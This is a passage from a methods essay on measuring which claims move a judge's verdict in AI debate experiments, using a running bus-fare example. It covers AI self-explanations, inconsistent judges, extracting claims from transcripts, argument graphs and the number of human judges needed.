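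The four-question test requires less of the judge, though. The experimenter supplies the claim, and if it is a yes-or-no claim, the judge doesn't have to decide how large a change to make. The debaters have also discussed what the claim would imply, whereas a model has little to go on when it guesses the exact age at which it would start predicting a higher income. The failures with tables are therefore strong evidence against asking a judge to name its crux, but weaker evidence against asking what it would conclude if ridership rose.

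### Larger models and trained models

Results differ on whether better models have this problem. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a strong one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the model's own classification would change. Each doubling in model size came with a 12-percentage-point increase in the share of edits that worked. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that their smaller models tended to do better, but in their main results the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on all six datasets.

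The difference may come from what counts as success. Swapping "terrible" for "great" is an obvious way to turn a bad review into a good one, and Kalyvas and colleagues could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Larger models may be getting better at finding a change that flips their answer, but not at finding the point where it flips.

Their results also give a reason not to ask the judge for its reasons first. When the models had to identify the main reason for their answer and then edit that part of the text, their edits more closely matched the evidence people had marked as important, but fewer of the edits flipped the answer. A judge might likewise name a claim that looks like a sensible crux to a human reader but has less effect on its verdict.

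The models in these three studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness: LLM Self-Explanations Help Predict Model Behavior* (2026) is more favourable about models' self-explanations.

Training can also make models better at predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues ran thousands of experiments with edited prompts and used the results to train models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on a kind of test they had not trained on, in which the prompt contained a hint and the model had to say whether its answer would change without it. An experimenter could train an AI judge on its own reruns in the same way. But training might also alter the judge's verdicts, so its predictions have to match the verdicts it gives after training. *Introspective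 Coupling* (2026) therefore compares a trained model's explanations of itself with the behaviour of both the original model and the trained one.

### Judges that ignore a finding or obey it too readily

If the judge doesn't move at all after being told that ridership would not rise, it may have ignored the finding, or it may have another sufficient reason for its verdict, such as the hardship of poor families. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) addresses a similar problem in law by changing the legal authority that a model has to apply and recording whether the verdict changes. But two authorities can properly lead to the same outcome, so the clearest evidence comes from cases where the correct verdicts differ. In the bus-fare debate, the judge's credence in C1 after the finding is a useful check. If it is still 0.50, the judge ignored the referee.

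A judge can also make the opposite mistake and treat the finding as an instruction to change its verdict. An experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how strongly a prompt can affect a judge. Before reading a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85% of the time with no special instructions, but only 13% of the time when the prompt gave it a false general belief about the topic. The prompt included instructions to answer from that point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may reflect how models balanced these two instructions rather than real changes of belief. A referee's finding should therefore describe the city and never tell the judge what it believes.

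The finding about green buses can't detect this kind of obedience, because it doesn't suggest which way a compliant judge should move. A better check is a finding that should matter slightly, such as that the city's ticket machines will soon need replacing. If this moves the judge as far as the finding on ridership does, the judge is probably reacting to being given a finding at all, and the size of its shift is weak evidence about the claim.

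Mentioning ridership again could also make it seem more important. The experimenter can test this by adding a run in which the referee looked into ridership but reached no conclusion. Suppose the extra mention lowers the judge's credence by 0.05 whatever the referee found. The two findings would then lead to 0.63 and 0.47 instead of 0.68 and 0.52. The swing would still be 0.16, because both numbers fall by the same amount. But the flip test would now wrongly pick out C1, because 0.47 is below one half.

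### Inconsistent scores

Even without any finding, an AI judge's scores may contradict its choices. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models rate answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the ratings and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of cases. The comparisons were also inconsistent with one another in 15.2% of the groups of answers tested, for example when the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

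The first figure makes the judge look worse than it is because it includes cases where two answers got the same rating and the judge preferred one of them, which is bound to happen on a five-point scale. But a coarse scale would cause the same problem in a crux test, since a judge that can only answer 0.50 or 0.75 can't report a shift from 0.60 to 0.68.

Wang and colleagues therefore used a scale with up to 100 points and averaged the model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an AI judge has a 60% chance of answering 0.60, a 30% chance of answering 0.70 and a 10% chance of answering 0.40, for an average of 0.61. After a finding that C1 is false, these chances might become 50%, 10% and 40%, for an average of 0.53. The most likely answer is 0.60 both times, so an experimenter who recorded only that answer would miss the shift of 0.08. If the model's provider doesn't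 reveal the probabilities, averaging the answers from many runs estimates the same number.

Together with a method for comparing answers in both orders, this reduced the two rates of inconsistency to 14.9% and 4.4%. The judges in these tests rated the quality of answers, so the rates for credences could be quite different. The experimenter can measure those rates by counting the runs in which the judge gives V a credence above one half and then rejects it.

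### Whether a model's crux is also a person's

The experimenter needs to find the AI judge's own cruxes if that judge will give the final verdict, but if people will give it, the experimenter needs to know whether the same claims would move them.

The comparison of human and AI judges by Carro and colleagues is the closest evidence. The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns each of at most 100 words. The human experiments had 507 participants in five conditions, which included a single adviser arguing for one answer and group discussion as well as ordinary debate. Eight models that were weaker than the debaters on standard tests also served as judges and gave more than 75,000 judgments. The table compares people who judged an ordinary debate alone with six of the models, which had no instructions about what to believe:

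| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The same debates helped people and badly misled Gemma, so it's doubtful that the same arguments persuaded both. The results don't show which claims each relied on, though.

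The models scored high before the debate, and Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. A model may therefore be almost certain of a claim that a person considers open. Suppose an AI judge agrees with the original bus-fare judge about what ridership would imply, but has a credence of 0.95 in C1 instead of 0.50. Its credence in V is then 0.78. C1 has the same swing of 0.40 for both judges, but its POM VOI is 12.8% for the person and only 3.4% for the model. An experimenter who wants to use AI judges to predict human cruxes should therefore use the model to estimate the swing, but ask people how likely they think the claim is.

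A claim that moves an AI judge may not move a person in the same way, because models and people can draw different conclusions from the same fact. Making the model less certain doesn't reliably solve this. When instructions about what to believe lowered the models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%, debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 60.1%. Debate also made human judges more accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. A claim that flips one AI judge should therefore at least be tried on several others before anyone treats it as a crux for people.

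Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts towards the side using them. A claim might move a person because of how a debater presented it, and an AI judge that ignored the presentation would miss that. For a debate that people will judge, AI reruns are best used to narrow a long list of claims to a few likely cruxes. The experimenter can then tell some people that a claim is true and others that it is false, and see whether their verdicts differ as the model's did.

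## What can be learned from the transcript alone

Researchers often can't question the judge after a debate ends. They may have only the transcript, the verdict, and perhaps the judge's credence at two points. They might still be able to rerun an AI judge, but a human judge is no longer available.

Suppose the bus-fare judge was at 0.60 before the closing speeches and at 0.72 after them. The defender of free buses argued in closing that people would leave their cars at home if buses were free, as they had in another city, and that fares were hardest on cleaners and carers. The opponent replied that the buses were already full at rush hour and that the council would cut routes once the fare money stopped. To work out what moved the judge, the researcher first has to list the claims in these speeches.

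### From speeches to claims

Two careful researchers could produce quite different lists:

| What the debaters argued | First researcher's claims | Second researcher's claims |
|---|---|---|
| People would leave their cars at home | Ridership would rise by a fifth (C1); most new riders would otherwise have driven | Free buses would reduce traffic |
| Fares are hardest on cleaners and carers | Fares fall mainly on the poor (C3) | Free buses would leave poor families better off |
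| Buses are full at rush hour | The buses are full at rush hour | The city could carry the extra passengers |
| The council would cut routes | The city would not cut bus service (C2) | The city could replace the fare revenue |
| Nothing explicit | None | The other city is similar to this one |

Both lists describe the speeches fairly. But the first researcher would never ask whether the two cities are alike, and the second could at best discover that the verdict depends on traffic, not that it depends on ridership.

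The first researcher splits the argument about cars into two premises, while the second keeps only its conclusion. Splitting gives the debaters more specific claims to check, but a long argument can then fill the list with its premises while a short one gets a single entry.

Debaters repeat themselves, so the researcher also has to decide which statements make the same claim. Reber and colleagues, who grouped cruxes from AI forecasts, used three standards for matching them. Under the strictest, two cruxes match if they address the same point of disagreement in different words. Under the next, they match if settling one would necessarily settle the other, even if one is more specific. Under the loosest, they match if settling either would end the same dispute, so "free buses would reduce traffic" and "most new riders would otherwise have driven" might count as one claim.

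Reber and colleagues used the middle standard for their main results. When they pooled 50 cruxes for each basketball game, the cruxes formed about 20 groups on average, with a range of 2 to 36 per game. They also matched questions with opposite answers, such as whether world demand for oil will have peaked in ten years and whether it will still be growing. This is sensible for counting cruxes, but anyone measuring swings has to record the direction of each claim, because reversing a claim reverses the sign of its swing.

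How a researcher rewrites an argument as a yes-or-no claim can also change its score. The defender never gave a figure for ridership, so "by a fifth" is the first researcher's addition. Another researcher could just as reasonably have written only that ridership would rise. Suppose the judge, while still at 0.60, was 90% sure of this vaguer claim and would have had a credence in V of 0.20 if ridership did not rise at all. To fit the earlier answers, the credence must be 0.45 if ridership would rise by less than a fifth. Confirming the vaguer claim would then raise the judge's credence to 0.64, and refuting it would lower that credence to 0.20. This swing of 0.44 is slightly larger than C1's 0.40, but the vaguer claim's POM VOI is only 5.5%, compared with 12.8% for C1.

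Unstated assumptions are the hardest to handle, because every argument has an unlimited number of them. The argument about cars, for example, assumes that the city will still have roads next year, which nobody needs to test. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) assumes that speakers mean to be coherent, and so adds the premises that a speaker's argument needs to reach its conclusion. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanently safe AI would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. The paper adds the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. This rule is useful, but two people can still fill the same gap with different premises. The defender's argument from the other city might assume that the cities are similar, or only that both have many drivers who live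 near a bus stop.

### How reliably models extract claims

Koçak and colleagues tested this kind of extraction on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them with AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately extracted each speaker's conclusions and premises, and a third model compared the results and produced a final version. They obtained 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, and 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

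Speakers left about 9% of factual premises unstated, compared with 32% of causal premises, 40% of definitions and 43% of value judgments. A researcher who lists only what the debaters said will therefore tend to miss disagreements about values and definitions. Adding unstated premises helps, but then much of the material comes from the models.

Two doctoral students checked the results for 30 speakers. They first extracted the arguments themselves, then reviewed what the models had produced. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models rarely misreport an argument. However, the students worked from the models' summaries of the interviews, so they could not have noticed anything the summaries left out.

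It is weaker evidence that the models found the only reasonable list. An earlier version of the system extracted 109 chains from the same 30 summaries, and the students were fully satisfied with 98. They had noticed some missing arguments, which explains part of the increase to 200. But one student also pointed out that the later version often turned what they had treated as a separate conclusion into a premise of a broader one. In their extraction, Andrew Ng concluded that AI and the internet would increase inequality, while the models made this a premise for his view that debates about controlling superhuman AI are a distraction. The student considered both versions reasonable and expected people to disagree about such cases too.

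The two models also had to find where pairs of speakers contradicted each other. Depending on the topic, both found a given conflict in 69–74% of cases, but they placed it at exactly the same premises in only 55–60%. The difference matters for a crux test because the conflict's location determines which claim the researcher tests.

Koçak and colleagues then asked the models which conflicts would disappear if the speakers settled another one. Between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks that fears of catastrophe are overstated, the models found seven conflicts. They traced four of these to a single question, whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. This is a good way to shorten a list, but it identifies what separates the speakers rather than what would move a judge. LeCun gives three separate arguments for his conclusion, so a judge who rejected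 one might still agree with him because of another.

No published method appears to estimate a judge's cruxes from the transcript of an AI debate. The closest work is probably that of Reber and colleagues, who gave a model one forecast for each of 59 basketball games and asked it to find the forecast's cruxes. These covered only 28.6% of the cruxes that a model found by comparing nine forecasts of the same game. Coverage was 37.8% when they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, so reading a single forecast did worse than chance. On 15 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, it did about as well as chance.

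A debate transcript should be more informative than a single forecast because it contains two opposing arguments. Some transcripts also name cruxes. In the protocol of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants try to find the right answer together. At each turn, a consultant identifies a crux from the previous exchange, updates its confidence and decides whether to switch to the other's answer. A reader can therefore see how a consultant's confidence changed after it named a particular crux. But the consultants' cruxes might not matter to an outside judge.

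### One change with many explanations

Even a perfect list would not reveal which claims moved the judge. The judge's credence rose from 0.60 to 0.72. As in the earlier example of Jeffrey's rule, raising their credence in C1 from 0.50 to 0.80 would explain the whole rise. C3 has a swing of 0.14, so if the judge became certain that fares fall mainly on the poor, this would add 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.07. The other 0.05 could come from the defender's pleasant style. If the effects simply add up, then

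change in P(V) = 0.40 × change in P(C1) + 0.14 × change in P(C3) + everything else

and many combinations give the same total:

| Credence in C1 | Credence in C3 | Everything else | Change in P(V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 (+0.12) | No change | 0 | +0.12 |
| No change | 0.50 to 1 (+0.07) | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 (+0.06) | 0.50 to 0.75 (+0.035) | +0.025 | +0.12 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 (+0.16) | No change | −0.04 | +0.12 |

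In the last row, the defender made an excellent case about ridership but annoyed the judge.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. The data fit several explanations equally well, and measuring the same change more precisely would not show which is right. The researcher has one equation and three unknowns, and a real debate would have many more than three.

The table understates the problem, because its swings came from questioning the judge, and a researcher with only the transcript doesn't know those either. Suppose that C1 alone caused the rise of 0.12. The judge's credence in C1 could have gone up by 0.30 with a swing of 0.40, or by 0.15 with a swing of 0.80, since both products are 0.12. In the first case, the defender argued better but the claim mattered less. The researcher cannot separate the strength of the argument from the importance of the claim.

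The researcher can calculate only a minimum for a claim's swing. If one claim caused the whole rise and the conditional credences stayed fixed, as Jeffrey's rule requires, its swing must be at least 0.12, because the judge's credence in the claim cannot rise by more than 1. If that credence started at 0.50, it could rise by at most 0.50, so the minimum is 0.24. Both figures apply only if no other claim moved the judge, and the researcher was trying to find out whether that was so.

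Dai and colleagues, who use prediction markets, face a milder version of the problem. They know which event settled a crux and roughly when, and they compare the average price in the 24 hours before it with the average in the 24 hours after. But they see only one of the two possible answers, so they score an average over many cruxes. In an ordinary debate, nothing settles the claims, so the researcher doesn't have even one answer.

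Recording the judge's credence after every speech would help. If it jumped after a speech that was only about ridership, C3 would be an unlikely explanation. But speeches usually cover several claims, and a jump could also be due to the speaking order. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas, for example, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the researchers could swap the order of the speeches, show the judge both versions and average the results. They couldn't do this when the debaters took turns, because the second debater's replies would have come before the arguments they answered. A researcher with only one transcript of a turn-taking debate cannot tell how much of the final shift came from having the last word.

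### Time spent, written reasons and guesses

The identification problem would be less serious if the transcript showed which claims mattered most. The easiest measure is how many words the debaters spent on each claim. This has some merit, as in the vacation debate, where good play narrows the dispute to the passport. If both debaters know what the judge cares about, the claim they are still disputing at the end is a good candidate for a crux.

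Word counts mainly track what the debaters found worth disputing, or merely had a lot to say about. They miss assumptions that both sides share, and a decisive point gets a low count if the opponent concedes it in a sentence. A debater may also spend a long time on a side issue because the real weakness is elsewhere.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also provides evidence that long stretches of a debate can make little difference. In the study, one model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's performance in three of five combinations of models. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.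 A researcher who counted words would nevertheless have treated the rebuttals as important. Removing them could still have changed individual verdicts if the changes cancelled out. Rebuttals may also matter more in a debate about bus fares, because the tasks in this study had correct answers that the judge could try to check.

If the judge wrote down reasons for the verdict, they are better evidence, because they at least come from the person or model that decided. A judge who writes "I was persuaded once I saw the ridership figures" has given a good reason to put C1 near the top of the list. But written reasons reflect what the judge noticed and thought worth mentioning, so they may leave out what the judge took for granted, such as the city's legal power to abolish fares. They may also include a claim the judge didn't need, because another argument was also sufficient. And many judges will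 write that the benefits outweigh the costs, which only restates the verdict.

An AI judge's reasons can also be little more than a summary of the debate. In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking whether it was right. The share of cases in which the judge checked the answer fell by tens of percentage points when a critic took part. If such a judge writes that the city would cut its bus service, it may only be repeating the opponent. A calculation or objection that neither debater made is better evidence that the judge thought about the claim, though it doesn't show that the verdict depends on that claim.

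The researcher could also give a second model the transcript, the verdict and the recorded credences, and ask it how the judge would have answered the four "what if" questions. These guesses would be enough to calculate a swing and a POM VOI, but they would depend on the second model's view of a sensible reading of the debate. If the second model has a lot of information about free buses, or gives more weight to poor families than the judge did, its guesses may reflect its own opinions instead of the judge's.

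Checking whether the guesses fit the recorded credence catches few of these errors. Guesses that imply very different swings can all pass the check, and so can a judge's own wrong answers.

Using the same model as the judge may not help much either. Reber and colleagues asked models to predict which questions a set of forecasts would disagree on. The models were at most slightly better at this for their own forecasts than for another model's. Predicting disagreements in advance differs from reading a finished debate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has special insight into its own verdicts.

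All three proxies would be more useful if researchers first tried them on debates where the judge was still available. They could compare the word counts, the written reasons and the second model's guesses with the measured shifts in the judge's view to find out which was closest. The result would apply best to similar debates with similar judges.

### Recomputing an argument graph

Some systems make debaters set out their arguments as a graph, in which each claim has a numerical strength and links to whatever supports it. A researcher can then delete a claim and recalculate the strength of the conclusion to see how far it falls. This doesn't require a judge, and it seems to be an exact test of whether the claim is the crux.

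*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system of this kind called CHAL. It is for "defeasible" questions, such as whether free will exists, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Each AI debater keeps a graph of its own position, with definitions, assumptions and evidence at the bottom, claims above them, and the thesis at the top. The debater gives each item below the thesis a strength from 0 to 1, and no item may be stronger than its weakest active support. So if the debater has to lower the strength of a piece of evidence, it may also have to lower the strength of the claims that depend on it.

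The system calculates the strength of the thesis from the claims that the debater has not withdrawn. With the default settings, the formula for n claims is

thesis strength = average strength of the claims × n / (n + 1)

The second factor increases with the number of claims. A thesis with one claim can never score above 0.5, however certain the claim is. The score is therefore not a credence, and a flip test with a threshold of 0.5 would make little sense.

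Suppose the defender of free buses has three claims in its graph: ridership would rise by a fifth (0.80), fares fall mainly on the poor (0.70), and the city would not cut bus service (0.60). The average is 0.70, so the thesis strength is 0.70 × 3/4 = 0.525. The researcher can then change the ridership claim in several ways:

| Change to the graph | Average claim strength | Thesis strength |
|---|---|---|
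| None | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| Withdraw the ridership claim | 0.65 | 0.433 |
| Weaken it to 0.30 | 0.533 | 0.400 |
| Weaken it to 0 but still count it | 0.433 | 0.325 |

Weakening the claim to 0.30 hurts the thesis more than withdrawing it does, because a withdrawn claim no longer lowers the average. None of these changes represents learning that ridership would *not* rise. A strength of 0 means that the claim gives no support, whereas the bus-fare judge would treat its falsity as evidence against abolition. To represent that, the graph would need a way for the claim's opposite to count against the thesis.

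The formula also does not account for relevance. If the defender added that the city's buses are blue, with photographs to prove it and a strength of 1, the thesis would rise to 0.62. Withdrawing that claim would then lower the thesis by 0.095, while withdrawing the ridership claim would lower it by only 0.045. By this test, the colour of the buses would be the crux, though an opponent would probably object to such a claim during the debate.

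The same quirks appear in a real example that Giovannelli and Kent published, in which a debater with an empiricist outlook considers whether free will exists. By the end, the debater has withdrawn two of its five claims, which last had strengths of 0.34 and 0.30. The remaining three have strengths of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.50, which gives a thesis strength of about 0.37. Keeping all five would have given about 0.35, so withdrawing two claims made the position slightly stronger.

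The weakest remaining claim is that people generally have free will in the sense that they respond to reasons and act without coercion. It answers the question most directly, but withdrawing it would lower the thesis by only 0.034. Withdrawing either of the other two, which concern the ability to veto an action and the effects of feeling free, would lower it by 0.044. Because the three claims have similar strength, the formula gives them about equal importance, regardless of their content.

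A formula that gave each claim a weight and let its opposite count against the thesis could correct much of this, but the result would still describe the debater's graph. CHAL's judge, which Giovannelli and Kent call the adjudicator, has no graph or belief of its own. It scores each challenge and the reply to it for logic and ethics. If the challenge wins by a large enough margin, the defender has to weaken part of its position. The adjudicator therefore affects the strengths in the graph but never gives a credence in the thesis.

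The adjudicator's standards can change which debater does better. Giovannelli and Kent ran debates on free will between an empiricist and a supernaturalist, with ten debates per setting and the same starting positions. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic, or logic and ethics equally. The supernaturalist did better when it scored only ethics, by a duty-based standard, although the arguments were similar. Deleting claims from either debater's graph would show a researcher how that debater had organised its case, but not which arguments would decide this adjudicator's verdict.

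The graph is still a good source of candidate cruxes, since it lists the debater's assumptions and shows which claims depend on each piece of evidence. It could also describe the judge's reasoning if the judge supplied all the strengths and agreed with the formula for combining them. But a judge who is available to do that could answer the four questions instead.

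## Measuring shifts with a panel of judges

A person who has heard that ridership would rise by a fifth (C1) can't start again and hear the opposite, as an AI judge can. When the judges are people, the experimenter can recruit many of them and tell different people different things.

All the judges read the same transcript of the bus-fare debate, and the experimenter then divides them at random into three groups. A referee tells the first group that C1 is true and the second that it is false. The third group hears nothing more. Every judge then gives a credence in the proposal to abolish fares and votes to accept or reject it.

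Economists call this an information provision experiment. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) surveys its use in areas from macroeconomics to health. *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can change what people believe an investment earns, even though they can't change what it really earns. Similarly, the experimenter can change whether half of the judges expect ridership to rise, though nobody can make it rise for only those judges.

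### How groups stand in for one person

Each judge has a credence they would report on hearing that C1 is true and another they would report on hearing that it is false. The difference is that judge's swing, but the experimenter only ever sees one of the two credences. Suppose three judges would answer as follows:

| | Credence in V on hearing that C1 is true | Credence in V on hearing that C1 is false | Swing |
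|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second judge | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Third judge | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For any number of judges, the average swing equals the difference between the averages of the first two columns. The experimenter can therefore estimate each average from a different group of judges and subtract one from the other, without knowing any individual judge's swing.

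The comparison works only if the groups start out alike. If the judges could choose which finding to read, those who already liked free buses might choose the good news, and the difference between the groups would partly reflect their earlier views. Random assignment prevents this. Chance can still put more supporters of free buses in one group, but such imbalances tend to shrink as the groups grow, and the experimenter can calculate their likely size.

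The group that hears nothing shows where the judges stood after the debate, which makes it possible to measure the upward and downward shifts separately. But it is a poor substitute for either of the other groups, because hearing from a referee may make judges feel more certain, or think more about ridership, whatever the referee found. Haaland and colleagues note that comparing two groups that both receive information, a design known as an active control, helps cancel out such side effects.

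### Findings about open questions

If nobody knows whether ridership would rise, the experimenter has no true finding to announce, and at least one group will hear something false. Researchers usually try to avoid deceiving participants. The deception may also fail, because a judge who knows the question is open has good reason to doubt a referee who claims to have settled it.

One solution is to hold the debate about an invented city, so the experimenter can decide the facts without deceiving the judges. But the judges may care less about a city that doesn't exist, and this method can't test a debate about a real one.

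Another method is to give each group real evidence that points in a different direction. Suppose that one city gained many riders after abolishing fares and another gained almost none. Judges who read about the first city might end with an average credence of 0.75 in C1, and those who read about the second with 0.25. If their average credences in V are 0.70 and 0.50, a difference of 0.50 in C1 has produced a difference of 0.20 in V. Dividing 0.20 by 0.50 gives a swing of 0.40 for a claim that the judges regard as settled.

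The division is valid only if the evidence affects the verdict through C1 alone. If the report on the first city also mentions that its buses became unbearably crowded, the estimated swing will be too small. The method also needs many judges to detect a small difference between the groups, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required.

Whichever method the experimenter uses, the judges should report their credence in C1 at the end, as the AI judges did. If they don't believe the finding, their response to it can't show how much the claim matters. Haaland and colleagues warn that a very surprising finding may make people trust its source less, and they recommend asking directly whether the information seemed credible.

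People also draw conclusions about things the finding doesn't cover. In an example from Haaland and colleagues, people who read about immigrants' effect on the labour market may also change their minds about what immigrants cost the state. A judge who infers from C1 that the buses must be frequent does the same. The experimenter should allow such inferences when the question is what the judge would think on learning C1. To hold the bus service fixed instead, the experimenter can give every group the same timetable.

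Judges may also guess what answer the experimenter hopes for and give it. Haaland and colleagues report that this seems to have a limited effect in some kinds of online survey but can matter more on sensitive subjects. A good check is to send the same people a later survey that looks unrelated, with a different layout and consent form, and that asks about bus fares among other things. If the groups still differ, the judges probably weren't just trying to please the experimenter.

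### How many judges the test needs

Suppose the experimenter records only votes. If p₁ is the share of judges who would accept V on hearing that the claim is true, and p₂ is the share who would accept it on hearing that the claim is false, a standard approximation for the number of judges needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ depends on how often the experimenter is willing to mistake an irrelevant claim for a relevant one. For the usual 5%, it is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power of the test, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power, it is 0.84, so the first factor is 2.80², or about 7.85.

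If 80% of judges would accept abolition on hearing that C1 is true and 40% on hearing that it is false, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.16 = 19.6, or 20 judges in each group. The approximation slightly underestimates the number needed for groups this small, so 25 or 30 would be safer. If the shares for C3, the claim that fares fall mainly on the poor, are 67% and 53%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.221 + 0.249) / 0.0196, or about 190 judges per group. C3 needs more judges because the difference between its shares is roughly a third as large as for C1, and the formula divides by the square of that difference.

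Testing more claims makes a false alarm more likely. If ten claims are all irrelevant and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of claims, so each irrelevant claim has only a 0.5% chance of passing. This raises z₁ to 2.81 and the first factor to 13.3.

| Share who accept V if the claim is true, and if it is false | Judges per group, one claim | Judges per group, ten claims |
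|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 20 | 34 |
| 0.67 and 0.53 | About 190 | About 320 |

Each claim needs two groups of judges, so ten claims like C1 would take 680 judges and ten like C3 would take 6,400. By comparison, Carro and colleagues had 507 human participants. They planned for at least 20 in each of ten groups, enough for 80% power to detect a medium effect.

Carro and colleagues used a refinement, the Holm–Bonferroni method. It compares the strongest of ten results with 0.5%, the next with a ninth of 5%, and so on, stopping at the first result that fails. It never finds fewer effects than the simpler correction, but it can still be strict. In one of their experiments, judges' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, but the increase was not statistically significant after the correction.

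The experimenter can use fewer judges by giving each one a finding on every claim, choosing "true" or "false" at random for each claim. Every judge then contributes to all ten comparisons, so 68 judges could replace 680. But each swing becomes an average over the possible findings on the other claims. Take the judge from earlier who thinks abolition is right if free buses would either cut traffic or relieve hardship. For this judge, the traffic claim has a swing of 0 if the referee confirms the hardship claim and 1 if the referee refutes it. The average is 0.50, compared with 0.10 when the traffic claim was tested alone. The combined design can therefore find redundant claims, but it gives a lot of weight to situations that the judge considers unlikely. Judges may also struggle to take in ten findings at once.

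### What credences save

Votes can miss a shift in the judges' credences. If everyone on the panel were exactly like the original bus-fare judge, they would all vote to accept abolition whatever they heard about C3, because credences of 0.67 and 0.53 are both above one half. The shift would not show up in any number of votes, but it would show up if even a few judges reported their credences. Vote shares of 67% and 53% can arise only if the judges differ from one another.

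Suppose the judges' credences follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 0.20. Then 67% of them are above one half if the average is 0.588, and 53% are if the average is 0.515. The corresponding formula for averages is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (standard deviation / difference between the averages)²

which gives about 120 judges per group instead of 190. The saving is a little over a third.

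Also asking each judge for a credence just before the finding can reduce the number of judges needed by much more. Most of the variation between judges comes from what they already thought, and the experimenter can adjust for this after measuring it. If the correlation between the credences before and after the finding is 0.80, the first credence accounts for 0.80², or 64%, of the variation in the second. The experimenter then needs only 36% of the 120 judges, or about 43.

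| Shares who accept V | Votes | Credences after the finding | Credences before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 20 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.67 and 0.53 | About 190 | About 120 | About 43 |

The smallest numbers are rough, and five judges per group is too few for an experiment. But for ten claims like C3, asking judges for their credences before and after would cut the corrected total from 6,400 judges to fewer than 1,500.

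Judges who have just written down 0.60 might stick with it to seem consistent. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that asking twice has little effect on the results. They still advise including a later question that differs from the earlier one, such as how the judge would vote if the city held a referendum.

### Why small panels exaggerate

An experimenter who tests ten claims will be most interested in the one with the largest swing. That swing is probably an overestimate, because the top claim usually ranks first partly through importance and partly through chance.

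Suppose all ten claims have a true swing of 0.10 in the share of votes, and the experimenter uses 20 judges per group. Chance alone gives each estimate a typical error of about 0.16. If the estimates are independent, the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.54 typical errors above the true swing. The apparent crux will therefore have an average estimated swing of about 0.10 + 1.54 × 0.16, or 0.35, although it matters no more than the other nine claims.

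Reporting only statistically significant results makes this worse. With groups of 20, an estimated swing has to be at least about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level. A claim with a true swing of 0.10 can reach that threshold only if chance inflates the estimate to roughly three times the true value.

The remedy is to test the winning claim again with new judges and report only the second result. The new judges had no part in choosing the claim, so their errors are as likely to understate its swing as to overstate it. If there is no money for a second panel, the experimenter can split the original panel in half at the start, choose a claim using one half, and measure its swing with the other.

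Scores based on information have another problem, even when the experimenter tests only one claim. If the experimenter puts the shares of votes into the formula for POM VOI in place of credences, the score measures how much knowing the finding would help someone predict a judge's vote. An irrelevant claim, such as the colour of the buses, should score zero. But the shares in two small groups will almost never be equal, and a difference in either direction raises the score, so the errors can't cancel.

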